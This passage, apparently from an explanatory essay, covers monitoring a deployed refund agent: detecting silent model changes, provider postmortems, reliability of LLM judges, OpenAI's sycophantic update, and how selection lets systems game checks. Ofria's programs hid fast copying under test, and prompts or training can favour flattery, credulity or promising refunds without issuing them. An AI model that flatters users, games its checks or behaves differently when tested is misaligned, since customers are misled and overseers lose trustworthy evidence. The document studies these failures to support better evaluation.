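The provider may update the model or the software that runs it, as when an OpenAI update in 2025 made ChatGPT flatter its users. A similar update might make the refund agent start granting late refunds to customers who sound upset. A provider may also use different models for different messages. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Anthropic screened prompts to its Claude Fable 5 model for sensitive subjects such as chemistry, and a weaker model answered flagged prompts in Anthropic's own apps. If the shop's provider did the same, a question about descaling a kettle with acid might go to a different model from a question about its lid.

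The agent may also accumulate memory. For example, it might record in December that a manager allowed a refund after 45 days as a favour. In March it may find the note and treat the favour as the rule. Ding and colleagues warn that an old summary can override fresh evidence because the agent's search ranks it higher. They also warn that an agent may repeat a procedure that worked once, even when it no longer fits the situation.

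The agent's decisions can also change when the documents it retrieves change. If it looks up the returns policy on the shop's website, and somebody in marketing adds a line allowing 60 days to return Christmas presents, the agent may then allow 60 days for all returns.

Finally, the customers change. In January, many are returning presents, so they have no order number and didn't pay for the goods. An agent that handled buyers well all autumn may handle these customers badly.

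The shop can use some of these changes to trigger its checks, rerunning them whenever the policy page changes and after every hundred new notes in memory. But a provider's update happens at another company, and no event marks the arrival of different customers.

Failures of this sort can last a long time. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) classed 53% of 36 verifiable public incidents with AI systems as silent, meaning people discovered them only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. The figure covers failures of every kind and leaves out those not yet discovered, so it is a poor measure of how common silent drift is.

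### Detecting a change without judging it

The developers in Parsons's example hashed a licence file to detect changes and left a lawyer to judge any new terms. The shop can hash its returns policy in the same way, but it can't hash the provider's model because it has no copy of the weights. Hashing the model's answers wouldn't work either, since rounding can change an answer even when the model is the same.

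Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, describe a statistical counterpart to the hash. With each token, some providers return the logarithms of the 5 to 20 highest probabilities that the model computed. These numbers fluctuate as well, but around an average that a test can track:

1. Send the model a very short prompt, the letter "x", and request one token of output with its log probabilities.
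2. Collect N answers as a reference, and N more later.
3. Average each token's log probability within each set. If a token is missing from an answer, use the lowest value that the answer does contain.
4. Compute S, the average distance between the earlier and later averages.
5. Mix all 2N answers, split them at random into two sets of N, and compute S again. Repeat this many times.

If aᵢ and bᵢ are the earlier and later averages for token i, and there are k tokens, then

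S = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₖ − bₖ|) / k.

The last step is a permutation test. If the model hasn't changed, it makes no difference which answers came first, so the real S should look like those from random splits. The p-value is the share of random splits that give an S at least as large as the real one.

Suppose a token has log probabilities of −0.50, −0.51 and −0.52 in three early answers, and −0.60, −0.61 and −0.62 in three later ones. The averages differ by 0.10. There are 20 ways to split six answers into an early set and a later set of three, and only two of them (the real split and the same split with the sets swapped) give a difference that large, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.1. With ten answers in each set there are 184,756 ways, and if every early value were again higher than every later one, the p-value would be about 0.00001.

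A prompt consisting of the letter "x" can help detect a change in the model even though it has nothing to do with refunds, because fine-tuning and similar modifications shift the probabilities for almost any prompt. These side effects make a change easy to detect, although they also make it hard to check.

Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 altered copies of five small open models. They fine-tuned some copies, on as little as one example, and removed weights from others or added random noise. They measured AUC, the chance that a method scores a changed model higher than an unchanged one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect detection gives 1.

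| Method | What it compares | AUC | Yearly cost of hourly sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | Accuracy on 100 multiple-choice questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | The text of answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The lead over the algebra questions is within the margin of error, but the difference in cost is very large, and cost matters for a check that runs continuously. Chauvin and colleagues mention an earlier project that ran a benchmark on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

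They then queried 189 endpoints (the addresses to which customers send requests) at ten providers every hour for over four months, and found 37 suspected changes on 29 of the endpoints. They set a strict threshold, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but no provider confirmed a change. Of the four providers they contacted, two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of those said it makes changes regularly.

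One of the 37 was probably trivial. The tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, which Chauvin and colleagues attribute to a superficial change in how the software divides text into tokens. Conversely, a quality check can miss a large change. Bajaj cites a study of agents whose accuracy stayed between 86% and 88% while the variety of their output fell by a factor of 6.5. A shop therefore needs both kinds of check. It also needs another way to detect changes in its memory, documents and customers, because these don't affect the model's answer to the prompt "x".

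In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared GPT-4 in March and June and found that the share of its generated code that ran directly had fallen from 52% to 10%. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) presents this as a change without a new version, but Chauvin and colleagues point out that the two versions were explicitly different. The result shows how much an update can change a model's behaviour, but not that OpenAI made the update silently.

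### When the provider hides log probabilities

Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. For the rest, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, use prompts for which two tokens almost tie as the most probable. If the two tokens' scores differ by Δ and no other token comes close, the leading one has probability

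1 / (1 + exp(−Δ / T))

at temperature T. Suppose the tokens tie exactly, and then an update raises one score by 0.01. At temperature 1, that token's probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, which would take a huge number of answers to detect. At temperature 0.001, it rises to 99.995%. A prompt that used to produce either token now produces only one.

To find such prompts, the researchers send a model many one-token prompts at temperature 0, three times each, and keep those that get more than one answer. Exact ties should almost never occur, but the rounding errors that interfere with ordinary tests make them common enough that the researchers found at least one such prompt on 78% of 131 endpoints.

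The researchers then record 50 answers to each of five prompts and later compare them with three new answers to each prompt. On altered copies of open models, the method reached an AUC of 0.9, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The best competing method that also used only the text of the answers reached 0.61 at the same cost.

In a 23-day trial on 53 endpoints, the method found eight lasting changes. A public changelog confirms one of them: on 29 January 2026, the provider Together AI began redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model.

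*You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) instead compares features of longer texts, such as emotional tone and range of vocabulary. A shop could apply this to replies that its agent has already sent, without extra model calls. But the replies would also change when the customers did, so an alarm wouldn't show whether the agent or the customers had changed.

### Three faults at Anthropic

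Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives an unusually full account of drift that began at a provider. In August and early September 2025, three overlapping faults in the infrastructure that runs Claude made its answers worse for some users.

On 5 August, Anthropic's routing software began to send about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers intended for a coming version that could take in a million tokens at once. On 29 August, a routine change in load balancing, which distributes requests among servers, made the problem worse, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Some users were affected much more than others because, once a request had gone to a wrong server, the follow-up messages usually went there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong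 type of server. On Amazon's cloud service, the share peaked at 0.18% of requests.

On 25 August, Anthropic misconfigured servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The servers then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should rarely appear, so an English answer might contain Thai or Chinese characters, and a program might contain an obvious syntax error. The fault lasted until 28 August for Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, and until 2 September for Sonnet 4.

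The third fault was in how the TPU servers picked out the most probable tokens. They used an approximate method to save time, and for certain batch sizes it gave completely wrong results, sometimes leaving out the most probable token. A workaround for a related problem had hidden this fault since December 2024. Anthropic removed the workaround on 26 August because its engineers believed they had fixed the cause. After that, the same prompt might work on one request and fail on the next, and switching on debugging tools could change the result. The fault affected Haiku 3.5 and possibly some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

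Anthropic tested its changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements and spot checks by engineers, and released them to a small group first. The evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Anthropic also says it relied too much on noisy evaluations.

Users noticed the fault, but their early complaints looked like normal variation in feedback. The symptoms differed between platforms, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with the load-balancing change. Anthropic fixed the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began. Its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), described the fault to customers on 9 September.

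Afterwards, Anthropic replaced the approximate method with an exact but slightly slower one, and added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process. It developed evaluations that distinguish working systems from broken ones more reliably, and committed to running quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. It also asked users to keep reporting problems, because evaluations and monitoring had not been enough.

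InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a programmer, Mike Hearn, who objected that Anthropic seemed to lack unit tests and was simply turning to more evaluations. His objection is a good one for the third fault, because the list of candidate tokens must include the most probable one whatever the prompt, and a program can check that exactly. But the test would have needed to run on TPUs at the right batch sizes, since the same code gave correct results on an ordinary processor.

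Each of these faults began with a change that Anthropic had deployed, so its checks had a trigger and still missed the problem. The shop would have had no trigger, because its code, its prompt and the name of its model stayed the same. Hourly log probability tracking would probably not have helped with the routing fault in its first weeks. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, there is only about an 18% chance that a day's 24 test requests will include one of them, and a single odd answer would barely change an average.

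### Claude Code in 2026

A similar episode followed in the spring of 2026, this time in a harness. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces nearly seven weeks of quality problems to three changes. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium to reduce delays, then reversed this on 7 April after users complained. On 26 March, it released a feature meant to discard old reasoning once if a session had been idle for over an hour. A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, so the agent kept losing track of why it had done things. On 16 April, Anthropic told the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls, then withdrew that instruction four days later.

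The deletion bug got past code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had gone stale, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. A refund agent with the same bug would lose its reasoning whenever a customer took a long break during a conversation, and a test suite of short, uninterrupted conversations would never reveal it.

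The word limit passed several weeks of testing, but when Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, one of them showed a 3% drop. Anthropic now runs a broad set for every change to Claude Code's system prompt and releases risky changes gradually. It also wants more of its staff to use the same version as the public.

### Pinned versions and compatibility gates

The simplest defence is to pin the model's version, which keeps the shop from receiving an announced upgrade before it is ready. But Chauvin and colleagues observe that customers have no practical way to check that a pinned endpoint keeps serving the same version. Model names stayed the same during Anthropic's faults of 2025, and also when Together AI redirected an old name to a different model.

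A team can pin a model more firmly by downloading an open model, running it on its own machines and hashing the weights. Using an open model hosted by another company does not give the same protection. In the study, 34 of the 37 suspected changes affected open models, although most of the endpoints served open models. Even when the model is pinned, the agent's memory, documents and customers can still change.

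For updates that a company wants, Chishti and colleagues propose compatibility gates. The company writes down measurable requirements, sorts its tests into categories by risk, and adopts an update only if every category meets its own threshold. In their example, a coding assistant must pass more than 95% of the tests on database code, follow the required data format every time, and commit no security violations.

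The separate thresholds matter because an update can improve the average while making one kind of case much worse. Suppose 10% of complaints involve split deliveries, and the old model settles 95% of all kinds correctly. The new one settles 80% of the split deliveries and 97% of the rest, for an overall rate of

0.1 × 0.80 + 0.9 × 0.97 = 95.3%.

The total has gone up slightly, but customers with split deliveries now get a wrong decision four times as often.

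The evidence for the gates themselves is thin. Chishti and colleagues tried them by hand with 25 prompts and seven Claude models, running each prompt three to five times. Database and login code did well, while tasks that required structured data failed in several ways. On one task, Sonnet 4's code passed every test one day and failed one the next. They say this suggests a silent change in infrastructure, but ordinary variation could easily explain it. A model that succeeds on 95% of attempts will fail at least once in five runs 23% of the time, and with 25 prompts at least one such reversal is almost certain. They acknowledge that they chose their thresholds by intuition and don't yet know how many runs a gate needs.

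A gate can block a model update only if the provider still offers the old version, which the shop can keep using while it tests the new one. If the provider changes the model silently, customers receive the update before the tests run. In that case the gate can only raise an alarm, and the shop can then revise the prompt, switch to another model or have its staff handle refunds.

### The cost of noticing late

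Suppose an update raises the refund agent's failure rate from 2% to 6% overnight. The agent handles 5,000 conversations a day, and the shop's staff grade 60 of them, chosen at random. With a known starting rate and a 5% chance of a false alarm, the shop needs about 180 graded conversations, or three days of grading, to have a 90% chance of noticing the rise. By then the agent has mishandled about 900 conversations, 600 more than it would have without the update.

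In general, if the shop needs n graded conversations, grades g a day and handles N a day, and the failure rate rises from p₀ to p₁, the number of extra failures before it notices is about

(n / g) × N × (p₁ − p₀).

A smaller rise in the failure rate can cause more failures before the shop detects it, because the number of graded conversations needed grows faster than the rise shrinks. If the rate goes from 2% to 3%, the shop needs about 2,000 graded conversations. Collecting them takes 34 days, and about 1,700 extra failures happen during that time.

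The €200 limit still caps what each wrong refund can cost, but it does nothing for customers whose valid claims the agent refuses.

Grading 300 conversations a day would reduce the 600 extra failures to about 120, but change detection takes less work. If log probability tracking raises an alarm within a day, the staff can grade 180 recent conversations at once, and the shop can stop the damage at about 200 extra failures. Some alarms will turn out to be harmless, but at about one alarm per endpoint per year, the shop can investigate them all.

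This works for a change that affects every request, but much less well for one like Anthropic's routing fault. If the fault had stayed at 0.8% of requests and every affected request had led to a wrong decision, which is surely too pessimistic, the shop's failure rate would have risen from 2% to about 2.8%. At 60 graded conversations a day, its staff would have needed about seven weeks to notice, but Anthropic fixed the fault in 30 days.

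## Checking properties that call for judgment

The shop can count the refund agent's mistakes only if its staff can recognise them. They can usually recognise a wrong refund decision by checking the order against the policy. The shop's fourth requirement, that the agent doesn't flatter or mislead customers, is harder to grade.

Suppose a kettle fails after 13 months and its owner asks for her money back. The agent thanks her for describing the fault, explains that the shop's 12-month guarantee has ended, and offers 10% off a new kettle. Every sentence is true, but if the law gives her two years to complain about a faulty product, she may now wrongly believe that she has no claim. One employee calls the reply misleading, while another calls it accurate and polite. A check for misleading replies therefore doesn't meet Parsons's criterion that two people never disagree about the verdict.

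### The oracle problem

In software testing, a test oracle is a procedure that distinguishes correct behaviour from incorrect. Often nobody has such a procedure, or only a person can carry it out, slowly. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) surveys this difficulty, which is called the oracle problem.

They describe the faults of real oracles by comparison with an imaginary one, the ground truth G, which always gives the right answer. A real oracle D is sound if everything it accepts is right, and complete if it accepts everything that is right:

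sound: D(a) ⇒ G(a)

complete: G(a) ⇒ D(a)

A check is sound if it never passes a misleading reply and complete if it never fails an honest one. A check that passes every reply is complete but useless, because it catches no misleading replies.

Barr and colleagues classified 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 on test oracles, which are ways of deciding whether a program behaved correctly. Most relied on a formal specification or derived the right answer from something else, such as an earlier version of the program. Others looked only for obvious faults such as crashes. 56 dealt with cases where no automatic oracle exists and a person is the last resort. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* treats oracles as heuristics, which are useful but sometimes lead to the wrong decision.

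### Partial checks

Some simple checks can catch part of the problem. In the 2025 Thoughtworks podcast, Parsons suggested that when a model cites a source, a program should request it and see whether anything comes back. This would catch invented articles and court cases, though Parsons concedes that it won't stop every hallucination. Ford would run the check in an isolated environment, because attackers have put malicious code at addresses that models commonly invent. The check is nearly complete, because an honest reply rarely contains a dead link. It is far from sound, though, since the kettle reply could link to the real returns policy and still mislead.

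Ford's parity check compares replies from a cheap model and an expensive one, so it would pass the kettle reply if both models left out the two-year rule. Somebody also has to decide how similar two differently worded replies must be to count as a match.

Metamorphic testing checks how two outputs relate, so the tester doesn't need to know the correct answer. For example, a tester who doesn't know the sine of 1.2 can still check that a program gives the same result for 1.2 and π − 1.2, because the two sines are equal. Passing this check doesn't prove the program correct, since a program that always returns zero would also pass. Parsons's pairs of credit applicants work the same way, because the tester can check that the two scores are equal without knowing what the correct score is.

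The shop can test for flattery with a similar pair of messages, in which the same customer is sure in one that the guarantee covers the fault and sure in the other that it doesn't. If the agent agrees with both, it is telling people what they want to hear, and the shop can see that without looking up the guarantee. But an agent that gives the same misleading answer to both messages will pass.

Random variation complicates these tests. If the agent approves a borderline claim on 80% of runs, whoever makes it, two identical messages will get different decisions

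2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%

of the time. The team therefore has to compare approval rates over many pairs. It also has to guess where the bias might be. A shop that varies only the customer's sex won't discover that the agent is short with people who write in dialect.

If the staff can write down what they object to, a model can check replies against those rules. *Agent Gym* (Omran, Zimmermann et al., 2026) describes Google Cloud software that compares an agent's decisions with a written rulebook. If a language model suspects a violation, the software repeats the check twice and reports the violation only if all three runs confirm it. Suppose each run flags 10% of honest replies and 80% of misleading ones, and the runs are independent. Requiring three confirmations cuts false alarms from 10% to 0.1% of honest replies, but it also cuts the share of misleading replies caught from 80% to 51%. The software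 treats ambiguous cases as compliant, which may be sensible for the invoices in the paper's demonstration. But the kettle reply is ambiguous, so it would probably pass.

### Agentic fitness functions

In August 2026, InfoQ published a proposal for agentic fitness functions, which leave the verdict to a model judge, a language model that grades work against written criteria. They grade proposed changes to software. An ordinary dependency rule can detect that two services have started to communicate, for example, but not whether that was a sensible design. The check works as follows:

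1. A proposed change triggers it, and the ordinary deterministic tests run first.
2. The software assembles an evidence pack, such as the change itself, the relevant design decisions and a list of who owns each service.
3. The judge applies a rubric, a list of separate criteria for one named concern.
4. The judge returns a structured verdict with a score, its confidence, the criteria violated, the evidence and a recommended action.
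5. If the judge's confidence is low, two judges disagree, or a mistake could do wide damage, the case goes to a person.

In InfoQ's sample verdict, a change that exposes payment details to other services scores 0.68, with a confidence of 0.74. The judge issues a warning and suggests a deterministic rule that would catch the same mistake in the future.

The judge's verdicts are only advisory until the team has calibrated it on 20 to 50 past changes that the team's architects have classed as acceptable, risky or unacceptable. The team repeats the calibration whenever it changes the model, prompt or rubric. InfoQ says the judge is "not an oracle". The proposal comes from participants in InfoQ's training programme for architects and includes sample code but no test results.

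Much of this would work for the refund agent. The shop could give a judge the conversation, the order and the returns policy, and ask whether the reply omits a right that bears on the customer's question. A separate criterion could cover unearned praise. The judge must treat the customer's messages only as evidence, because a customer might write "grade this conversation as excellent". If the judge keeps flagging the same omission, the harness can add the two-year rule to every reply about an expired guarantee, and an ordinary test can check that it does.

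The advisory stage is less useful for conversations than for code. A code change can wait for review, but a customer has usually read the agent's reply before the judge's verdict arrives. Architects also tend to write down their design decisions, while few companies have written down what counts as flattery. Escalation may also take a lot of staff time. If the agent handles 5,000 conversations a day and the judge is unsure about 10% of them, staff who previously graded 60 a day would have to grade 500.

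### What thirty cases can establish

Suppose the shop's staff label 30 past conversations, marking five as misleading, and the judge agrees with 27 of the labels. The agreement rate is 90%, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 74% to 97%. This calibration is enough to identify a hopeless judge, but not to distinguish a mediocre one from a very good one.

The shop mainly wants to know how many misleading replies the judge catches, but only five of the 30 cases are misleading replies. If the judge caught four of them, the interval for its catch rate is 38% to 96%. Its other two mistakes would then be false alarms, a rate of 8% across the 25 honest replies.

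Even if those rates are exactly right, most flags will be false. If 100 of the 5,000 daily conversations (2%) are misleading, the judge will flag 80 of them along with 392 honest ones, so only about one flag in six will be correct.

Raw agreement is also a poor measure when one answer is much more common. A judge that passed every reply would agree with the staff 98% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

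κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader uses each label. The judge that passes everything gets a kappa of 0. In the 30 cases, the staff flagged five replies and the judge flagged six, so pₑ is 0.7 and kappa is 0.67.

### How well model judges agree with people

Agreement between judges depends heavily on the question. *SciIntBench* (2026) tested whether models follow the norms of research integrity. Three people labelled 1,000 responses using a common rubric, and each pair agreed on 90.5% to 93.2% of them. Two model judges agreed on 96.3% of a larger set.

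People agree much less about which of two research ideas is better. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), human annotators gave the same answer only 44% of the time. The two AI judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, agreed with people about 64% of the time and with each other 82% of the time. Opposite preferences were rare, so most disagreements were between a preference and a tie. The two judges may share biases, so their agreement isn't evidence that they were right.

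The shop can have two employees separately grade the same hundred conversations to find out where flattery falls in this range. If they often disagree, no judge can match both of them, and the shop should rewrite its criteria before it buys a better judge.

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges in about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, a benchmark in which people choose the better of two chatbot answers, judges that matched people about 85% of the time had a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of only about 0.48. Most of the gap probably arises because the percentages exclude cases that people called ties, while kappa seems to include them. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but if the three labels (first answer, second answer and tie) are equally common, as they assume, chance agreement is one third, and 85% agreement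 would give a kappa of 0.78.

Their other results are easier to interpret. On JudgeBench, whose questions have objectively correct answers, kappa ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and second from last on JudgeBench, so a judge's performance on one task is a poor guide to its performance on another.

A judge can also be consistent without being right. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B almost always repeated its verdicts, but it favoured one position so strongly that the answer in that position won about 69% of the time. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two models score 300 answers three times each. The models gave identical scores each time for 97% and 92% of the answers, but their scores correlated with the average of nine human raters at only 0.28 and 0.34. The raters' scores correlated with each other at 0.97. Both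 models were old and small, so newer ones may well do better, but the result shows why a repeatability test can't replace a comparison with people.

A judge may also change its verdict when run again on the same input. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each at temperature 0, with the model version fixed. On one benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts between runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5% to 10%. The main judge's overall rankings barely moved, so the shop can trust an average over many conversations more than a verdict on any single one.

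Saberidokht's *From weeks to a day* reports that a judge's scores at Airbnb varied by about 1% between runs, while the improvements the team wanted to measure were only 1% to 3%. The team now stores each verdict and reuses it when the same output recurs. This stops the score from changing when nothing else has, but it also preserves any wrong verdict. A majority vote over repeated runs doesn't guarantee a correct verdict either, because it selects the judge's usual answer, which may be mistaken.

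LLM judges that rank work equally well can still differ widely in how harshly they mark. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 judges mark 977 Brazilian practice essays on a 1,000-point scale. Each judge's marks correlated with human marks at between 0.47 and 0.56, but the harshest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart on average. In a pass/fail check, the choice of judge could therefore determine the result. Adjusting each judge's marks using 30 to 100 human-marked essays removed most of the error that this kind of adjustment can remove.

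### When the judge changes

A model judge is a learned model, usually behind a provider's interface, so it can drift like the agent it grades. A second judge can check the first, but it needs checking too, as does every judge added after it.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had three judges and their next versions score the same research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5, although many people expect newer judges to be stricter. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score but wrote a different, relevant explanation for each one, so anyone who read only the explanations would have thought it was working. Switching from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 replaced 59% of the proposals in the top 30%.

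Zhang and Yang distinguish three faults by their remedies:

| What goes wrong | How it appears | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The standard moves | Scores rise or fall together, in the same order | Recalibrate the scores |
| The order changes | Some pairs of items swap places | Score everything again |
| The scores bunch together | Most items get the same score | Don't use the new judge |

By one estimate, about 200 test calls are enough to identify the fault if the test items come from the judge's actual task. Mistral-Small 3.2 could still distinguish good code from bad in code review.

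A judge's verdicts can stop matching people's even when the judge hasn't changed. *PromptOps* (2026) calls this judge drift and attributes it to changes in users, policies or the mix of cases. For example, a judge calibrated on cases about kettles may do badly on cases about fitted kitchens.

When the average grade falls, the shop has to find out whether the agent or the judge has changed. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, proposes having the current judge periodically regrade a fixed set of anchors, which are items that people have already labelled. The refund agent can't affect these old conversations, so if their grades change, the judge must have changed. Li tracks the gap between the judge's grades and the human labels with a betting method like the one for repeated checks of an agent.

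The anchor set has to be fairly large. Li replaced one Gemini judge with another that was slightly more lenient. With 50 anchors, one regraded for every 20 new items, the method detected the change in only 7% of trials. With 200 anchors, one regraded for every five new items, it detected the change in all trials on one data set and 83% on the other. Too few anchors can also cause the method to attribute a change to the wrong part. In one experiment where only the judge had become harsher, the method responded so slowly with the smaller set that it attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 trials.

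Anchors end the regress because people label them, and Li assumes those labels remain valid. If the law changes or the shop decides its staff have been too forgiving, somebody has to relabel the anchors.

### ChatGPT's flattering update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

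The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual evaluations, including tests of mathematics, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. The safety evaluations that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. But some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

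No release test measured sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but the release process included none of that work. OpenAI hadn't asked the testers to look for sycophancy either, and some of them were more concerned about the model's change in tone. The company had to weigh good measurements against a few people's unease, and it released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

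The release finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see a problem, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. Its first, shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and described the answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous". At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

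In the longer post, on 2 May, OpenAI announced that it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. Problems such as deception, hallucination and personality could now block a release even if the A/B results looked good and the only evidence was indirect or came from testers' impressions. OpenAI also planned to offer some updates to volunteers first and to announce even subtle changes.

The A/B test met Parsons's criterion, since anyone who counted the ratings would have got the same total. But people often like flattery, so the fault probably improved the score, and a larger test would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. A shop that relies on customer satisfaction ratings to check its agent has the same problem, because the kettle's owner may give five stars to the agent that thanked her and talked her out of a valid claim.

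A missing check can be added later. Once OpenAI knew what to look for, it could write a test, much as programmers do after they find a bug.

A team can test for a property, or ask testers to look for it, only after somebody has named it. Omran and colleagues remark that evaluations "only check what the developers thought to measure". OpenAI's published guidelines for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy, but the company hadn't turned that guideline into a release test or an instruction to testers.

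People can sometimes notice a fault before they can name it, as OpenAI's testers did. The shop could have its staff read some conversations without a rubric and note anything that seems odd. If the agent picks up a bad habit that affects 2% of conversations, a random sample of 60 has about a 70% chance of including at least one example. A reader still has to notice it, and the shop has to take the remark seriously even when every measurement looks good.

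## When the agent responds to the check

Suppose the shop writes a test for flattery, and its developers then reword the refund agent's prompt until the test passes. The pass is weaker evidence that the agent doesn't flatter than if they had written the prompt without the test, because they chose the prompt because it passed. This breaks the independence premise, which is that the system does not behave differently because of the check. The premise also fails if the agent edits the test, or treats a message differently because it looks like a test.

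### Guarding and selecting

A fitness function in evolutionary computing determines which candidates survive, whereas an architectural one only checks whether a design keeps its intended properties. An evolutionary search keeps whatever scores well, including variants that the person who wrote the function would have rejected on sight.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018) includes a case in which researchers used evolutionary search to repair a faulty sorting program. They scored each candidate by whether its output was in order. The search found a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because it had nothing out of order.

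In another, Charles Ofria was studying self-copying programs and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster. He ran each new mutant in a separate test environment and removed it if it copied faster than its parent. Copying speeds levelled off for a while, then started to rise again. The programs had evolved not to copy themselves when they received the test environment's inputs. They were far too simple to have any idea of a test. Ofria's procedure removed the mutants that copied quickly during the test, so the fast copiers that remained were the ones that happened to be slow there.

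A guard becomes a selector when a team uses its results to choose which version of an agent to keep. The shop does this if it tries many prompts and keeps the one that scores best, picks a model by its score on the same cases, or trains a model on the grades. A developer who rewords the prompt after every failure does the same thing more slowly. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) accordingly counts successive versions of an agent configuration as a lineage under selection.

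Structural checks have the same weakness if the rule differs from what the architect meant. For example, a helper class could get round the simpler ArchUnit rule. A human developer might never think of that, but a coding agent that keeps changing the code until the build passes is more likely to add one, because the helper makes the error message go away.

### The best of 100 prompts

Suppose the shop writes 100 versions of the prompt and tests each on 50 difficult complaints, with a target of settling 85% correctly. Suppose also that every version has a true success rate of 80%, which is below the target, and that their successes are independent.

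A single prompt has only a 1.85% chance of getting 46 or more right. The chance that at least one of the 100 does so is

1 − (1 − 0.0185)¹⁰⁰ = 85%.

On average the winner gets 46.4 out of 50 right, or 92.8%, which is almost 13 percentage points above its true rate of 80%. A confidence interval doesn't correct this. For 46 out of 50, the 95% interval runs from 81% to 97%, which excludes the true rate. The 95% guarantee applies to a prompt chosen before the test, but the shop chose this one because of its result.

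Real prompts do differ in quality, so some of the winner's lead is usually genuine. If scores are roughly normal, the genuine share is

σ_q² / (σ_q² + σ_e²),

where σ_q is the standard deviation of true quality among the prompts and σ_e is that of the luck in the scores. Here σ_e is about 5.7 points. If σ_q is 3 points, the share is about 22%, so a winner that scores 15 points above the average is probably only about 3 points better. The search was still worth doing, but the score greatly exaggerates what it achieved.

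Luck inflates the winner's score less when there are more cases. If the prompts were equally good and were tested on 500 complaints instead of 50, the winner's score would be a little over 4 points too high.

Testing on more cases, or on new ones, does not correct a fault in the measure itself. If the check reads only the agent's reply and not the payment records, a prompt that leads the agent to promise refunds without requesting them will pass on 50 cases, on 500, and on any new cases the shop collects. If even one of the 100 prompts has this effect and scores well because of it, the search may well choose it.

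### Traits that spread without a reward

Training repeats this kind of choice many times. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's outputs, and the training procedure makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the process obeys an equation that Price published in 1970 for natural selection. Let s be 1 if a reply has some trait and 0 if it doesn't, and let ω be the factor by which a training step multiplies that reply's probability. The share of replies with the trait then changes by

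Cov(ω, s) = average of ωs − (average of ω) × (average of s).

The trait doesn't have to cause the high grades. It only has to be more common in the replies that get them.

For example, the shop might reward only correct refund decisions. At first, 20% of the agent's replies accept the customer's story without looking up the order. Most customers are honest and the agent is still bad at reading orders, so these credulous replies are correct more often than the others. If one training step makes them 1.2 times as probable and the others 0.95 times as probable, the average of ω is 1 and the covariance is 0.24 − 0.20 = 0.04. The share of credulous replies rises from 20% to 24%, even though the shop didn't reward credulity itself.

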